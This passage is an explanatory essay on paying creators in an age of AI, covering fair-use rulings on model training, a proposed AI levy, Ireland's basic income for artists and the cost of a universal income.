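Whether companies need licences depends on the courts. American law permits some unlicensed copying as fair use, which judges decide partly by considering whether the copying harms the market for the original. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The $1.5 billion settlement therefore compensates authors for the piracy and doesn't set a price for training. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case.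 Courts have rejected the fair use defence of ROSS Intelligence, which used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing search tool. That tool did not generate new text, so the case doesn't settle the question for chatbots.

The two judges disagreed about market dilution. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one company can use a model to produce far more books than any number of schoolchildren could. He wrote that dilution could often defeat a fair-use defence, and that Meta won largely because the authors had offered hardly any evidence of it. Researchers have since found signs of dilution in sales of self-published novels. But authors would still have to connect the harm to a particular company's copying, and a model trained only on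 licensed or out-of-copyright books might dilute the market just as much.

Even if creators won every copyright case against AI companies, some would receive little or nothing. Payments would go to people who have already published, so a 20-year-old illustrator with no published work would get nothing. Where a publisher or studio owns the rights, it would get much of the money. Copyright also protects the wording of a proof but not the theorem, so mathematicians have almost nothing to license.

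### A levy on AI companies

A levy would avoid the need to prove who copied what. Many European countries already charge a small fee on devices that people use to copy music and films, and pass the money to creators through collecting societies. The legal scholar Martin Senftleben has proposed a similar levy for AI, with the money going to these societies' social and cultural funds. Canada applied the principle to streaming in 2024, when its regulator ordered large online services to contribute 5 percent of their Canadian revenue to domestic content. The regulator expected this to raise about C$200 million a year.

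A levy could raise large sums because it grows with the industry. At 5 percent, it would raise $5 billion a year from $100 billion of annual AI revenue. The United States has about 2.5 million artists on the government's broad count, which includes designers and architects, so an equal split would give each $2,000 a year. Paying each $20,000 would require a 50 percent levy or an industry ten times as large.

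Somebody would also have to decide how to divide the money. If collecting societies pay people according to past sales, most of it will go to those who are already successful, but paying everyone equally gives people a reason to register as artists. AI companies would pass part of the cost on to their customers, some of whom are artists. A country acting alone might also struggle to collect from a company based abroad. But a levy is the only one of these payments that would rise automatically as AI took over more creative work.

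### Ireland's basic income for artists

Ireland has tested the most direct alternative to market pay, a regular public income for artists. Between August 2022 and February 2026, the government paid 2,000 artists and culture workers €325 a week, or €16,900 a year. *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* (Baker, 2026) reports that officials chose them at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants. A control group of about 1,000 received a small payment for taking part in the research. Recipients could earn as much as they liked from art or other jobs without losing the payment.

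The random draw makes this the best evidence available on what artists do with a secure income. Recipients spent several hours a week more on their art than the control group did, and were less likely to suffer from anxiety or depression. According to a cost-benefit analysis by the consultancy Alma Economics, they earned over €500 a month more from the arts and about €280 a month less from other work. As Throsby's model predicts, people who wanted to make art used the money to spend less time on their other jobs.

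The analysis also estimated the benefit to society at €1.39 for every euro of public money. Tabachnikoff (2026), in *Second tranche of successful Basic Income for the Arts applicants notified*, similarly says that the scheme's economic benefit exceeded its cost. But most of that benefit is the artists' improved well-being, which the consultants converted into euros. The scheme did not raise enough tax to cover its cost. Artists also reported their own hours and feelings, knowing that good results might persuade the government to continue the scheme.

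The trial lasted only three and a half years, so few people can have risked giving up another career for it. Recipients could also still sell their work and find other jobs during the trial. €325 a week is a useful supplement to those incomes, but hard to live on alone. The researchers compared a few thousand artists in a market that the scheme barely affected. Alma Economics estimated that a larger, permanent scheme would produce 22 percent more art and lower art prices by 9 to 25 percent. Artists without the payment would then earn less, much as they do when AI adds to the supply.

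The government announced in October 2025 that it would make the scheme permanent. It will again choose 2,000 artists at random and pay each of them €325 a week, this time for three years, after which a different 2,000 will replace them. The permanent scheme therefore doesn't guarantee any artist a career. *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027* (Casey, 2026) puts the cost of a full year at €34.4 million, almost exactly the total of a year's payments to 2,000 artists.

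More than 10,000 people applied. Loughlin (2026) reported in *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a ‘shambles’* that officials had approved just 780 by mid-October and notified about 450 more in November. By early December the total was 1,247, and the remaining places were being held until the last appeals were decided. Of 166 applicants who appealed after being found ineligible, 150 had lost. In The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026), unsuccessful applicants called the process "maddening" and said it lacked transparency. Some of this is ordinary administrative trouble, but the main difficulty will remain, because officials have to decide who is an artist before they can pay artists. AI will make that decision harder if someone can use it to produce a portfolio in an afternoon.

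Paying 10,000 artists would cost about €170 million a year, which Ireland could afford if voters wanted it. The government has still not published the final report on the pilot.

### A universal income

A universal income would go to everyone, so no official would have to judge a portfolio. It would also reach people whom arts schemes leave out, such as the amateur who has never sold a painting and the copywriter who writes novels at night. But at the Irish rate it would cost about €68 billion a year for four million adults, roughly half of all Irish government spending. Replacing existing benefits could cover part of that. The rest would require much higher taxes or a far richer economy, which AI companies say they will create.

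Most people would not use a universal income to become artists. In an American experiment that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Those who received $1,000 worked a little over an hour less each week and spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. There was no clear increase in education overall, though younger recipients may have studied more. The Irish artists used their money differently because they already wanted to make art. So a universal income would probably help people with a strong creative drive continue their creative work, without creating many more such people.

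A universal income would also be too small to cover the other things creative work needs. A weekly violin lesson at €40 would take about an eighth of a weekly income of €325. The teacher would receive the universal income as well and might charge less, but would have less financial reason to take on beginners who don't practise. Players could rehearse more often, but they would still have to rent a hall and find an audience. These costs hardly matter to a novelist with a laptop, but an orchestra, a film crew or a university department can't work unless someone covers them.

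Ireland pays for theatres, festivals and venues separately from its basic income for artists. Its Arts Council, which funds them as well as individual artists, received €140 million in 2025, about four times the yearly cost of the basic income.
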